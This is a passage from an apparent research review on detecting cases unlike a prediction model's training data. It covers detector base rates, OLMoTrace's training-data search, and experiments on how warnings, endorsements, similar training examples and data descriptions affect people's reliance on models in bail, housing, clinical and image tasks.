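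The benchmarks are also of limited help in deciding whether to use a prediction. When a picture belongs to none of the categories a classifier was trained to identify, any label it gives is wrong, so detecting a foreign picture is the same as detecting an error. That isn't true of the 19-year-old defendant, for whom the model's prediction may well be right. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark for medical images, comes closer to the defendant's situation by treating some changes separately. For example, one of its classifiers identifies surgical instruments, and some test pictures contain more smoke than usual. The instrument in a smoky picture still belongs to a category the classifier was trained to identify, so rejecting the picture could discard a correct answer, as with Guérin and colleagues' brightened pictures.

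### When unusual cases are rare

Even a good detector produces mostly mistaken flags if unusual cases are rare. Suppose that 20 of a hospital's 1,000 patients are unusual, and that a detector flags 90% of the unusual patients and 10% of the ordinary ones. It flags 18 unusual patients and 98 ordinary ones, so only 18 of the 116 flags, or 16%, are right. In general, the share of correct flags is

πs / (πs + (1 − π)f),

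where π is the share of cases that are unusual, s the share of those that the detector flags, and f the share of ordinary cases that it flags. For half the flags to be right in this hospital, f would have to fall from 10% to 1.8%.

The detector from Xu and colleagues' comparison that missed 20% of foreign pictures and rejected 5% of familiar ones would do somewhat better. If those rates held, it would flag 65 cases, 16 of them correctly. Its AUROC doesn't show what share of flags would be correct, because it doesn't depend on how common unusual cases are.

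The same detector can be much more useful where unusual patients are more common. If another hospital adopts the first hospital's model and 200 of its 1,000 patients are unusual, the detector flags 260 patients, 180 of them (69%) correctly. A detector may therefore be more useful in the first weeks at a new site than in routine use at the site where the developers built the model.

These figures count a flag as correct if the patient is unusual, whether or not the model's prediction is wrong. Suppose the model errs on 40% of unusual patients and 15% of ordinary ones. In the first hospital, it would make about 22 errors among the 116 flagged patients (19%) and 133 among the 884 others (15%). The detector would therefore miss 133 of the model's 155 errors, and about 94 of its flags would warn clinicians about predictions that were correct. The ordinary patients who are flagged may be somewhat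 harder to predict than the rest, which would make the flags more informative than this. But when unusual cases are rare, most errors will usually be on ordinary ones.

### General-purpose models and their training text

All these measures need the training sample, or at least a detector built from it. Users of general-purpose language models rarely have either, because developers usually keep the training text private. The text is also so vast that almost any topic appears in it somewhere, so a simple check for similar material would nearly always find some.

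The OLMo models are an exception, because the Allen Institute for AI, which develops them, publishes their training data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches all 3.2 billion training documents, which contain 4.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), for passages that also appear in a model's answer. The tool first finds the longest passages in the answer that occur word for word in the training data. It keeps the passages with the rarest words, which comes to 23 passages for an answer of 450 tokens. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each passage, merges overlapping passages and repeated documents, and ranks the documents by how relevant they are to the question and answer. The search takes about 4.5 seconds, because the developers sorted the text in advance so that the tool can look up a passage much as a person looks up a word in a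 dictionary.

In a test on 98 conversations with an early version, an expert rated the top document's relevance at 1.90 on average, on a scale from 0 to 3. This measures whether the documents are on topic. Liu, Blanton and colleagues did not test whether answers with more matches were more often correct, so nobody can yet use the matches to measure the model's reliability.

The connection is probably weak, because the tool searches the training data for wording from the model's answer, whereas a resemblance judgement concerns the question. A false statement that many websites repeat will produce plenty of matches. Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn that a matching document may not have caused the answer and should not count as evidence for it. In one of their examples, an OLMo model solves a competition maths problem, and the tool finds one step, the number of ways to choose 4 things from 10,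 word for word in the training data. Many problems involve that calculation, so the match doesn't show whether the model had seen a problem like this one.

A lack of matches is also hard to interpret. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test of OLMoTrace on computer code in which the researchers had renamed variables and other items. On passages longer than 15 tokens, the tool was much worse than a rival method at ranking the true source first, because every changed name interrupts the match. Paraphrasing would presumably interrupt matches in ordinary text too. The tool can still help with the more modest task of checking a claim. If a model gives the date of a building, for example, the user can open a matching document, see where it came from and decide whether to believe it.

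### Unrecorded features and changed relations

A detector gives two cases with identical inputs the same score, even if they differ in ways the inputs don't record. For example, the OECD guidance describes 1,4-dihydroxybenzene, a chemical that can turn into a much more reactive substance after an organism absorbs it. The model receives the structure of the original chemical, not the structure of the substance that causes the harm. According to the guidance, such cases are usually the hardest to identify in advance.

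A detector of this kind also cannot detect that the same features now lead to different outcomes. This happened with the cardiac patients in Dam and colleagues' study. At the academic hospital, 2.2% of them died or returned to intensive care within a week, while the model from one teaching hospital predicted an average of 6.0%. That hospital performs no cardiac surgery, so a lack of similar training cases could explain the error. But the other teaching hospital's model was further off, predicting an average of 8.5%, even though cardiac patients made up about half of that hospital's sample.

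That second model still ranked the academic hospital's cardiac patients almost as well as the hospital's own model did, with an AUROC of 0.756 against 0.773, so a test of ranking would not have revealed the problem either. Dam and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from each hospital's rules for admitting and discharging these patients and from surgical technique, since the second teaching hospital mostly uses minimally invasive surgery.

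Counting outcomes would have revealed the error quickly. Among the academic hospital's first 200 cardiac patients, the second teaching hospital's model would have predicted about 17 deaths or returns to intensive care, but about 4 would have occurred.

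## Experiments with unusual cases, with and without a warning

A detector's score affects a decision only if someone acts on it. A person who receives a prediction for an unusual case has to notice that the case is unusual, realise that the model may be wrong about it, and decide how far to depart from the prediction and in which direction. Researchers have studied these steps by giving people a model's advice on a mixture of ordinary and unusual cases. In some experiments, participants had to spot the unusual cases themselves. In others, they received an unusual-case warning, a message identifying the case as unusual.

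### Young defendants and short biographies

Liu and colleagues gave people no warning. They used three models. The first was the bail model, trained only on defendants aged 25 or over. The second predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and was trained only on people aged 26 or over. The third used a short online biography to predict which of five professions a person had, such as surgeon or teacher. It was trained only on biographies of at least 281 characters.

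For each model, the researchers recruited 1,296 online workers in the United States and assigned them at random to six groups of 216. Every participant made predictions about ten cases of the kind in the training sample and ten of the kind it excluded. One group worked without any help from the model. The other five first practised on a few examples with the model's predictions and explanations, and three of these groups also saw its predictions during the test.

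The results for the group that worked alone, without the model, are the percentages of correct answers on the cases that this group saw.

| Task | People, familiar cases | Model, familiar cases | People, unfamiliar cases | Model, unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking the terms of release | 60.9 | 68.4 | 55.9 | 55.0 |
| Reoffending within two years | 60.0 | 65.5 | 54.5 | 56.1 |
| Profession from biography | 63.5 | 84.1 | 68.4 | 76.6 |

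On the bail task, the model was 7.5 points more accurate than people for older defendants and about one point less accurate for younger ones. People caught up only because the model's accuracy fell by 13 points on the younger defendants, while human accuracy fell by 5.

No group was reliably more accurate than the model alone, even on unfamiliar cases, where the model performed poorly. On familiar cases, every group was less accurate than the model in all three tasks. On unfamiliar defendants, the groups were about as accurate as the model. On unfamiliar biographies, they were still less accurate.

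Liu and colleagues also measured how often participants' answers matched the model's. In the two tasks about defendants, they matched about ten percentage points less often on unfamiliar cases. The researchers thought people seemed to recognise that the model was more likely to be wrong on these cases. However, matches also became less frequent in the group that never saw the model's predictions and so could not have been reacting to its advice. Perhaps these participants and the model both relied mainly on the criminal record when the defendant was older, but differed in how they treated youth.

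People who were good at spotting the model's mistakes would reject more of its wrong predictions about young defendants without rejecting more of its right ones. On the bail task, participants agreed less with the wrong predictions, but in all five groups that had practised with the model, they also agreed less with the right ones. When the defendant was young, three of the six groups agreed more with right predictions than with wrong ones, but two of those three groups could not see the predictions during the test.

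With biographies, agreement was slightly higher on the unfamiliar, shorter texts. The difference was under 4 points, usually under 2, and statistically significant in only one group. Liu and colleagues suggest that longer biographies make people confident enough to overrule the model even when it is right. In a pilot study, 15 people from a university who talked through their decisions were indeed more confident about biographies than about defendants.

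The table suggests another explanation. People working alone did better on the short biographies, with 68.4% right against 63.5%. When the model is right, anyone who answers correctly also agrees with it, so agreement can rise because people's own answers improve, even if their trust in the model stays the same.

None of this tests resemblance judgements directly, because participants apparently had nothing to compare the cases with. Liu and colleagues reproduce the instructions, which explain the task and the practice phase but not which defendants or biographies the model had learned from. A participant looking at a 19-year-old had no way of knowing that the training sample contained nobody that young. Liu and colleagues note that, at the same time, Chiang and Yin (2021) were studying how people rely on a model when they know there is covariate shift.

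In the pilot study, participants who had not been told about the training sample tended to reject a prediction when the explanation contradicted their intuitions. For example, the model treated a violent offence as a sign that a defendant would keep to the terms of release, and one participant thought it should be the other way round. The researchers suggest that people facing serious charges may be more careful. Either way, the participant's objection applies as much to a 40-year-old, whom the training sample covers well, as to a 19-year-old.

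Some groups could also experiment with the model. On the bail task, for example, they could move a slider to change the defendant's age and see whether the prediction changed. More of these participants found the help useful, but they were no more accurate than participants with a fixed explanation and agreed with wrong predictions about as often. They were more likely to name age as one of the facts that had most influenced them. Age was what separated the new cases from the training sample, but drawing attention to it did not help people who didn't know why it was relevant. The slider shows what the model predicts for a younger defendant, but it doesn't show that the training data included no younger defendants.

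### Apartments with too many bathrooms

Few online workers know much about bail, which may have limited what they could notice. Housing is more familiar to them. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) describes four experiments in which 3,800 online workers estimated the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York. They could see eight facts about each apartment, including its floor area, number of bathrooms and distance from the subway. Most of them also had help from a linear model.

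The model added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. This worked well for ordinary apartments, but the model ignored the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so it priced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms $700,000 above an otherwise identical one with a single bathroom. Neither one bedroom nor three bathrooms is strange by itself, so checking one feature at a time could miss the problem. The contrast model of similarity predicts that people will tend to miss such combinations too.

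The first experiment had 1,250 participants in five groups. Four groups had a model that used either two of the eight facts or all eight, and its formula was either visible or hidden. The fifth group had no model. After ten practice apartments with their actual prices, participants worked through twelve more. Those with a model guessed its prediction, saw it, and then estimated the price themselves.

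The last two apartments were the unusual ones. One was real and had one bedroom and two bathrooms, and the other was invented and had one bedroom and three bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues put them last because people tend to trust a model less after seeing it make a mistake.

On ordinary apartments, participants with a model were more accurate than those without one, although they would have done better still by copying its predictions. On the real apartment with two bathrooms, participants with the model were more accurate than the model itself but less accurate than participants without it. People evidently knew enough to price this apartment more sensibly than the model did, but seeing its prediction made their estimates worse. The researchers suspect anchoring, the tendency to keep an estimate close to a number one has just seen.

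Seeing the model's formula made participants do worse. For the three-bathroom apartment, participants who could see the formula stayed closer to the model's excessive price than those who could not. For the two-bathroom apartment, the groups did not differ reliably in how far they departed from the model, but those who could see the formula made larger errors. One might have expected the formula to help, since it showed participants that each bathroom adds $350,000, from which they could work out why the price was too high.

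In the second experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues checked whether New York's high prices had confused people. They divided the prices by ten, to match typical prices in the United States, and recruited 750 new participants. As before, those who could see the formula stayed closer to the model's price for the apartment with three bathrooms. For the one with two bathrooms, the difference was in the same direction but was not statistically significant.

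The third experiment changed the order of events. Its 1,000 participants estimated the prices of all twelve apartments before hearing anything about a model. They then went through the apartments again, saw a prediction for each, and could revise their estimates. This allowed the researchers to calculate the weight of advice, which is how far someone moves towards a recommendation:

W = |u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|.

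Here u₁ is the person's first estimate, u₂ the revised estimate and m the model's prediction. If someone first estimates $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.6 million and revises the estimate to $1 million, they have moved a quarter of the way to the prediction, so W is 0.25.

The weight of advice did not differ significantly between participants who saw the two-fact formula and those who had the eight-fact model with its formula hidden. It also did not matter whether the predictions were attributed to a model or to a human expert. This time, participants who could see the formula corrected the model's mistakes on the unusual apartments about as well as the others.

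### Why the visible formula did harm

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues offer two explanations for the difference between the experiments. One is information overload, in which people busy with the formula's numbers fail to look closely at the apartment. In the third experiment, participants priced each apartment before they saw a formula, so they already had a chance to notice the odd combination.

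The other explanation is that the experiments gave participants different numbers to anchor on. In the first two, participants made their final estimate while looking at their own guess of the model's prediction. Those who could see the two-fact formula guessed accurately, which for an overpriced apartment meant guessing high. Participants who could not see it often wrongly assumed that the model would allow for the odd combination, so they guessed too low. That low number may have pulled their final estimate in the right direction. In the third experiment, all participants looked instead at their own initial estimate of the price.

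The fourth experiment removed the guessing step, so participants no longer had such a number in front of them. All 800 participants used the two-fact model, with its formula either visible or hidden. They saw five ordinary apartments and then three more, of which the first and third were unusual. Both unusual apartments had one bedroom and three bathrooms, but one measured 726 square feet and the other 350.

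Half the participants saw a message in red above each unusual apartment, saying that the apartment had "an unusual combination" of bedrooms and bathrooms. A second message below the apartment asked them to take this into account.

As before, participants who could see the formula stayed closer to the model's excessive prices when they received no messages, so anchoring on a guess of the model's prediction cannot be the whole explanation. With the messages, participants departed further from the model on both apartments, and seeing the formula no longer made a significant difference. The two groups' estimates were almost equally far from the model's price on the larger apartment. The difference on the smaller one could easily have arisen by chance, but the experiment does not rule out a small effect.

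This fits the idea that the formula had distracted people from the apartment. But the messages also told participants which two features made the apartment unusual, and to use that information. Some people may have noticed the three bathrooms anyway and lowered their estimates only because the message implied that they should. An experiment that highlighted the two numbers without calling them unusual could separate these explanations.

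An unplanned comparison provides more evidence for overload. In the first two experiments, the group that saw all eight parts of the longer formula was the worst at guessing the model's predictions and at estimating the prices of ordinary apartments. However, that formula lowered its predicted price for each additional room, to compensate for overlap with the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. Participants may have thought this was a mistake and trusted the model less, which would also have made their estimates worse.

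These results raise a concern about the FDA's independent-review criterion, which relies on showing clinicians the basis for a recommendation. A clinician studying that basis has less attention left for what is unusual about the patient. The apartment experiments do not show that this happens in medicine, where users know the subject and have more at stake, but they do show that more information about a model does not necessarily make its mistakes easier to catch. The third experiment suggests a simple precaution, which is to have people make their own prediction before they see the model's. But its practice phase was also shorter, which may explain some of the improvement.

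People may also be limited in what they can perceive. In *Outlier Blindness*, Payzan-LeNestour and Woodford (2018) argue that the brain represents improbable values poorly because it devotes most of its activity to probable ones, and they report a series of laboratory experiments that support this idea. It may help explain why someone would miss how extreme a single test result is. It applies less well to the apartments, which were odd because two unremarkable numbers occurred together.

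### Adjustments that vary too little

People who notice an unusual case still have to change the prediction by the right amount. DosSantos DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) report three online experiments on this problem in *Warnings and Endorsements*. They hypothesized that people adjust an algorithm's predictions by too similar an amount across all cases, when they should adjust more for unusual ones.

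Suppose a model's forecasts are 2 units too high on ordinary cases and 20 units too high on unusual ones. A person who sees only ordinary cases can learn to subtract 2, and one who sees only unusual cases can learn to subtract 20. Someone who sees both and subtracts 8 from every forecast will adjust too much on ordinary cases, leaving those forecasts 6 units too low, and too little on unusual cases, leaving those 12 units too high.

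The first experiment compared participants in these three situations. Those who faced a mixture ended up, on average, 143% to 176% further from the best possible prediction than those who faced only one kind of case. Unusual cases cannot fully explain this difference, since the comparison includes people who saw only unusual cases. Participants had difficulty changing the size of their adjustment from one case to the next.

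Nearly everybody who uses a prediction model at work is in this situation. If 20 of a hospital's 1,000 patients are unusual, a clinician will form habits based on the other 980. Adjusting the model's predictions only slightly, or not at all, will work well for most patients but not for the rest.

*Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* describes a similar habit in people who know something that the algorithm does not. The hypothesis is that they take an average of their own prediction, h, and the algorithm's, m, and always give the algorithm the same weight, w:

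final prediction = wm + (1 − w)h.

A nurse might always give the model's prediction and their own equal weight. For a patient on a beta blocker, the model estimates a 10% risk of deterioration, while the nurse, who knows about the drug, correctly estimates 40%. The average is 25%, which is far too low. For another patient, the model's 10% is correct and the nurse's 30% is only a hunch. The average is 20%, which is too high. The nurse should give the model less weight in the first case and more in the second, which a constant weight doesn't allow.

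### Warnings and endorsements

In their second experiment, DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues tested two kinds of message. A warning appeared when a case's feature values were unlike those in the training data, and an endorsement appeared when they were similar. Warnings reduced participants' average distance from the best possible prediction by 35%, endorsements by 28%, and the two together by 49%.

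Endorsements helped almost as much as warnings, even though they appear on cases where the model already does well. If people adjust too uniformly, they change the model's predictions too much in those cases, and an endorsement gives them a reason to leave the predictions alone. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) reports two similar benefits in a study of 225 people, who learned how well an AI system did on particular kinds of case. The descriptions could improve accuracy both by helping people identify the system's failures and by making them rely on it more where it was more accurate.

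The effects of the two messages overlap only a little. If each had removed its usual share of the distance left by the other, the combined reduction would have been 53% (0.65 × 0.72 is about 0.47), which is close to the actual 49%. A hospital that already showed warnings might therefore still gain from adding endorsements, even though a user could in principle infer one from the absence of the other.

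The messages probably do not solve the whole problem. Suppose that people who see only one kind of case are 10 units from the best prediction on average. The first experiment's results imply that people who see a mixture would be 24 to 28 units away. If both messages together cut that by 49%, 12 to 14 units would remain. This estimate is rough because it assumes that participants in both experiments started from about the same distance.

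A warning that only labels a case "unusual" doesn't show how unusual it is. A model trained on defendants aged 25 or over may be almost as accurate at 24 as at 25, but much less accurate at 18. Defendants aged 18 and 24 would still trigger the same warning. A judge who departed equally from the model's score in both cases would repeat the mistake the warning is meant to prevent. The third experiment therefore included cases with features just outside the range of the training data. DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues report that warnings and endorsements still worked when these borderline cases were included.

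### Knowing which way to adjust

In the apartment experiment, the adjustment was easy once people had noticed the problem. Anyone who has lived in a home knows that a third bathroom adds little value to a one-bedroom apartment, so the warning did not need to include an instruction to lower the price.

A warning that the training sample contains nobody under 25 gives a judge a reason to doubt the score for a 19-year-old, but does not indicate whether the true risk is higher or lower. The judge needs some knowledge of how young defendants behave to adjust in the right direction, which is another instance of the extrapolator's circle. A judge without that knowledge might reasonably give the score less weight and look for other evidence. But a judge who feels obliged to react to the warning might adjust the estimate in an arbitrary direction, which could make it less accurate.

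It is also harder to tell whether people adjusted correctly. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues invented both apartments in their warning experiment, so there were no sale prices to compare with people's estimates. They counted a larger departure from the model's price as an improvement because the model's prices were plainly too high. That seems fair for a 350-square-foot apartment with three bathrooms, but it would be a poor measure in a courtroom or hospital, where moving far from the model's prediction may be a big mistake.

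The wording of a warning may matter for the same reason. The apartment message named the two features that did not fit together, so people knew what to think about. Many detectors, such as the autoencoder that Dam and colleagues tested in intensive care, produce only a single score. A clinician who learns that a patient's record is in the top 1% for unusualness has to work out whether the cause is a rare disease or a difference in how often nurses record blood pressure. The apartment experiment provides no evidence about warnings that give only a score.

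### Mistaken warnings

Every warning in the apartment experiment was correct, because the researchers had designed the unusual apartments themselves and attached the message only to those. Real detectors make mistakes, and a false alarm (a warning on a case that the model handles well) can lead a person to spoil a good prediction.

Whether warnings help overall depends on how often they are mistaken and on what people do in response. Suppose that a warning on an unusual case improves the user's prediction by an average amount G, and that one on an ordinary case worsens it by an average amount L. If π is again the share of cases that are unusual, and s and f the shares of unusual and ordinary cases that the detector flags, warnings help on balance when

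πsG > (1 − π)fL.

The detector in the earlier hospital example flagged 18 unusual patients and 98 ordinary ones, so its warnings would be worth having only if G were more than 5.4 times L. At a new site where 200 of the 1,000 patients are unusual, the same detector flags 180 unusual patients and 80 ordinary ones, and its warnings could be worth having even if G were less than half of L. In the apartment experiment, f was zero, so the warnings would almost certainly pass this test if people adjusted in the right direction.

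The experiments measured something like G, but not L. L may be more than trivial, because participants in the apartment experiments already lost accuracy by adjusting the model's predictions for ordinary apartments, and a mistaken warning would encourage them to adjust more. But a user who checks a flagged patient's record, finds nothing odd and keeps the prediction loses only a little time. An experiment could estimate L by attaching warnings to some ordinary cases at random.

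Endorsements raise the opposite concern, that people will accept the model's errors. The hospital's detector would endorse the 884 patients it did not flag. Only two of them would be unusual, but most of the model's errors would be among those 884. People who took an endorsement to mean "this prediction is right" would be more likely to accept these errors. An endorsement would still be useful if people took it to mean that they had no special reason to depart from the model, which is all that a resemblance measure can support.

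Endorsements are most dangerous when the relation between features and outcome has changed. In Dam and colleagues' study, the model from one teaching hospital greatly overestimated the risk for cardiac patients at the academic hospital, even though the teaching hospital's own sample included many cardiac patients. A detector that compares recorded features could well have marked these patients as familiar. Clinicians there might have suspected that the predictions were too high, and that endorsement would have given them a reason to ignore their suspicion.

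### Professionals and long use

The participants in the bail and apartment experiments were online workers who spent a short time on a task they would never do again. Professionals might need a warning less. An estate agent would probably notice that three bathrooms are unusual in a one-bedroom apartment, and an experienced nurse may see at once that a patient is out of the ordinary. But professionals may be no better than anyone else at knowing what was in the training sample, and for that they would need a warning as much as online workers do. They also have their own views about the outcome, which could make them more willing to depart from a model and less willing to follow a warning about when to do so.

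Repeated use could change the effect of a warning in either direction. Each participant in the apartment experiment saw at most two warnings, all of them correct. Clinicians using the hospital's detector would see about five false warnings for every correct one. They might reasonably start to skim the warnings, which would then do little good for the few patients for whom they mattered.

Experience could also teach people how to respond, if they find out what happened to the patients. In the hospital example, the model is wrong about 22 of the 116 flagged patients. A clinician who sees a tenth of them will see about 12 patients and two errors, which is too few to learn from. The hospital could learn more by pooling results across clinicians, then tell them whether the model's predictions for flagged patients tend to be too high or too low.

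## Experiments that show people similar cases or describe the data

An unusual-case warning gives users the result of software's comparison between a new case and the training cases. Other aids leave the comparison to users and give them information for it, such as a description of the training sample, a few similar training cases, or the model's record on cases of the same kind. This information could help a clinician judge whether a patient resembles the training cases. It could also improve the final decision without improving that judgment, or only make the clinician feel better informed.

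### What clinicians ask for

Mingels, Piehl and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, interviewed eight clinicians and eight people who develop or introduce medical AI, all in the Netherlands. Most interviewees thought that clinicians should be able to compare their patient with the model's training population.

The clinicians wanted to know where the data came from, how many patients there were, whom the developers had left out, and how the patients were divided between categories. One asked whether a model built only on cancer patients in category N1 would suit a patient in category N2. Mingels and colleagues give an example of users overlooking such limits. A Dutch tool called INFLUENCE estimates the risk that breast cancer will return in patients who have completed curative treatment, but people have used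 it to choose the first treatment.

Some of this information would help less than the clinicians hoped. One wanted to know the number of training patients to estimate how good the model was, but a sample of 100,000 may still contain nobody like the patient. Another objected to fixed age limits because some 72-year-olds function better than their age suggests. That may justify adjusting a prediction, but if the model uses age in years and its sample stops at 70, even a very fit 72-year-old is outside the sample.

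The interviewers also showed everyone three kinds of document, all describing the same model. A Model Card is a one- or two-page summary that Google designed mainly for developers. Model Facts is a version for clinicians, based on the boxes that summarise a drug's benefits and risks. TRIPOD-AI is a checklist for academic papers about prediction models.

Participants liked the Model Card least and the first page of Model Facts most. But the Model Facts example left out the sample size, the exclusions and the mix of patients, which a clinician needs to compare a new patient with the training cases. The TRIPOD-AI example included the exclusions and the mix, but participants found its account of the mix overwhelming and too technical. Its layout reminded them of a journal article. They suggested a table, a graph or an interactive comparison inside the clinical software.

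These preferences are only a rough guide to which format is best, because everyone saw the documents in the same order and the examples also differed in whether they used bullet points, prose or a table. Mingels and colleagues invited 26 clinicians and 18 did not take part, so the 8 who did may have been unusually interested in the subject. Even so, many of them said that they or their colleagues would not have time to read about a model.

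*Exploring Practitioner Perspectives on Training Data Attribution Explanations* reports interviews with ten practitioners about tools that trace a model's output to particular training examples. The practitioners knew little about these tools and did not use them. End users were open to explanations based on training data but did not necessarily prioritize them.

### Descriptions of the training sample

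Researchers have mostly tested data descriptions like those the FDA recommends by asking readers what they think of them. In *Data-Centric Explanations*, Anik and Bunt (2021) rewrote the technical datasheets that accompany some data sets as questions and answers for ordinary users. The answers gave some general information and covered how the developers collected the data, who was in it, what it was suitable for, and what problems it might have.

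All 17 people in a first round of interviews liked the idea of describing a system's training data, and 16 thought such a description could affect their trust in the system. In a second study, 27 people considered four imaginary uses of AI. They felt that the descriptions helped them reflect on how developers had trained the system, and that this was especially important when the stakes were high.

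Trust is a poor measure of whether a description works, because disclosure can raise trust whatever the data are like. Anik and Bunt found that the effort of providing the information generally left a good impression by itself. One machine-learning expert they interviewed feared instead that a list of possible problems would make people complain even about a fair system. Anik and Bunt later proposed, in *Understanding and Mitigating the Negative Consequences of Training Dataset Explanations* (2023), using such descriptions to study the harm that explanations can do.

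Readers may also not understand the information they are given. Mingels and colleagues cite a study by Frey and colleagues in which people did not understand Model Facts or its table of performance and validation results.

None of these studies measured whether readers could tell which individual cases the data covered. An experiment could do so by giving people a description of a sample and asking them which cases in a series resemble the sample. Until someone runs this experiment with clinicians, the argument for data descriptions depends on users' opinions of them.

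### Similar cases from the training sample

People who see a few training cases don't have to imagine the sample from a summary. In Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, 26 people thought aloud as they made predictions with a model's help. Half used census records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, and half used a short biography to predict a person's profession.

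Each participant first judged 16 cases alone and then saw the same cases again with the model's predictions. For eight cases, they also saw feature weights, which estimate how much each fact or word contributed to the prediction. For the other eight, they saw the two most similar training cases, each with the model's prediction and the true answer. The researchers included extra cases that the model got wrong, so its accuracy in the experiment was only 62.5%.

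With feature weights, participants were right 60.6% of the time about income and 64.4% about professions, not much different from the 61.1% and 60.0% they had scored alone. With similar cases, they were right 71.1% and 71.2% of the time, better than either they or the model had done alone.

Results with the two aids differed only when the model was wrong. When it was right, participants answered correctly in 114 of 130 cases with either aid. When it was wrong, they answered correctly in 34 of 78 cases with the similar examples, but in only 16 of 78 with feature weights. Working alone, they had answered about 44% of these cases correctly, the same as with the similar examples. The examples therefore let people benefit from correct predictions without making them more likely to accept wrong ones.

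Chen and colleagues think that the main reason was that participants could see the model's mistakes on the similar cases. Their breakdown of the 78 wrong predictions supports this:

| Model's predictions for the two similar cases | Wrong predictions about the new case | Participant answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 23 | 20 |
| One wrong | 22 | 5 |
| Both right | 33 | 9 |

In this experiment, the model was always wrong about a new case when it had been wrong about both similar ones. A mistake on only one of them was much weaker evidence that it would be wrong about the new case, and participants usually followed the model.

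Participants did more than copy the answers they saw. Anyone who always gave the true answer for the nearest training case would have been right 63% of the time about income and 60% about professions. Some participants questioned whether the examples were similar. One pointed out that the difference between an associate's and a bachelor's degree could matter at a particular person's age. Others learned from the examples. One got a better idea of what an organisation did and changed the answer from "psychologist" to "teacher".

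Feature weights, by contrast, seemed to interfere with people's own judgement. They appeared as coloured highlights in the biographies, and one participant said that the highlights made them "think less". Eleven participants preferred feature weights and 10 preferred the similar cases. Seven of the 11 who preferred feature weights had done better with the similar cases, so asking users which display they prefer is a bad way to choose one.

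The experiment was small, and the researchers advise caution about its statistics. About three-quarters of the participants had often used machine-learning tools or considered themselves experts. Thinking aloud may also have made participants examine the examples more carefully than they would at work. Because the researchers had added extra errors, participants saw two wrong neighbours more often than they would in ordinary use.

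The choice of examples also matters. Chen and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment by Wang and Yin (2021), which found no evidence that examples led to better decisions than feature weights did. Participants saw only training cases that the model had predicted correctly, so they could not learn from its mistakes.

The improvement in final decisions is therefore fairly clear, but it is weaker evidence of people's ability to judge resemblance. If the model was wrong about two nearby cases, users have evidence that it does badly on cases of this kind, and they can act on that without considering how well the sample covers the new case. The nearest training cases can also be far from the new one. For a 19-year-old defendant, they might be two 25-year-olds, and if the model was right about both, a judge who overlooked the age difference could be reassured.

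### When the model and the user disagree about similarity

The two training cases that a model treats as most similar may look quite different to a person. An image classifier turns each picture into a list of numbers and learns to give pictures in the same category similar lists. It can do this using patterns that people don't notice or can't see, so the picture with the closest list may not look similar.

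In *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support* (2023), Liu, Tian and colleagues asked online workers whether a picture showed a butterfly or a moth. Beside the picture, the workers saw one labelled butterfly and one labelled moth from the training sample, but not the model's prediction. They were right 60.5% of the time when the examples were the ones an ordinary classifier treated as closest to the picture, and 77.5% of the time when the examples were chosen at random. The classifier was 97.5% accurate, so a very accurate model can still choose examples that lead people to do worse than they would with random ones.

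The researchers then trained a model to match human judgements of similarity as well as to classify. They showed workers a reference picture and two others, and asked which of the two looked more like the reference. This produced 4,000 judgements for butterflies and moths and 2,000 for chest X-rays. If people judged picture a to be more like reference r than picture b was, the model received the penalty

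max(d(r, a) − d(r, b) + 1, 0),

where d is the distance between two pictures' lists of numbers. Suppose that a is at a distance of 2 from r and b is at 4. The formula gives max(−1, 0), so there is no penalty. If a is at 3 and b at 2.5, the model disagrees with people about which is closer, and the penalty is 1.5. Training reduced the sum of these penalties and the usual penalty for classification errors, with equal weight on each.

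With examples from this model, workers correctly identified 95.3% of the butterflies and moths. Workers without medical training also had to recognise pneumonia on X-rays. They were right 79.1% of the time with this model's examples, 63.8% with the ordinary classifier's examples and 65.9% with random ones.

A simulation suggests that the human judgements, rather than the extra training, made the examples more helpful. Liu, Tian and colleagues used drawings of imaginary insects and a simulated person with a known idea of similarity. When they replaced that person's judgements with comparisons based only on the correct labels, the examples became less helpful than the ordinary classifier's.

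However, the new examples didn't look much more similar to the test pictures. When workers compared the closest example in the same category from each model, they preferred the new model's choice only 53% of the time for butterflies and moths, and the difference for X-rays could have been due to chance. The large gain in accuracy may have come mostly from the example in the other category. Workers who pick the category of the better match are right only if the example from the correct category looks closer than the other one, and an ordinary classifier does not ensure this.

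Participants classified the cases themselves without seeing a prediction, so the experiment could not show whether the examples helped people decide when to rely on the model. The examples might even make it harder to judge how well the sample covers a case. Liu, Tian and colleagues warn that a few close examples do not represent the whole data set and may give users a distorted impression of it. For instance, a radiologist who always sees a convincing match could conclude that the sample is full of similar patients.

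A designer could also keep the classifier unchanged and use a second model to find examples that look right to people. Liu, Tian and colleagues call this persuasion rather than justification, because the examples would no longer reflect how the classifier reached its prediction. They could also hide signs of a problem with the classifier. If the classifier's own closest matches for an X-ray look nothing like it to a radiologist, the classifier may be relying on something irrelevant, such as a mark left by the scanner.

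### The model's record on cases of the same kind

Instead of showing examples, a hospital could report how often the model is right about similar patients. Cabrera and colleagues tested statements of this kind in 2023 on three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, labelling satellite images and identifying birds. Each group had 25 people, and each person judged 30 items. The researchers scripted the AI system's answers, which were right for 19 of 20 ordinary items but only three of ten items from two types that were difficult for the system. Some participants saw a message beside each difficult item, such as a statement that the model was 20% accurate for items of that type.

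For reviews and birds, people who received both the system's answers and the messages were more accurate than people working alone, but not significantly more accurate overall than people who received only the answers. For satellite images, the groups did not differ overall, probably because people were right about 90% of the time without help.

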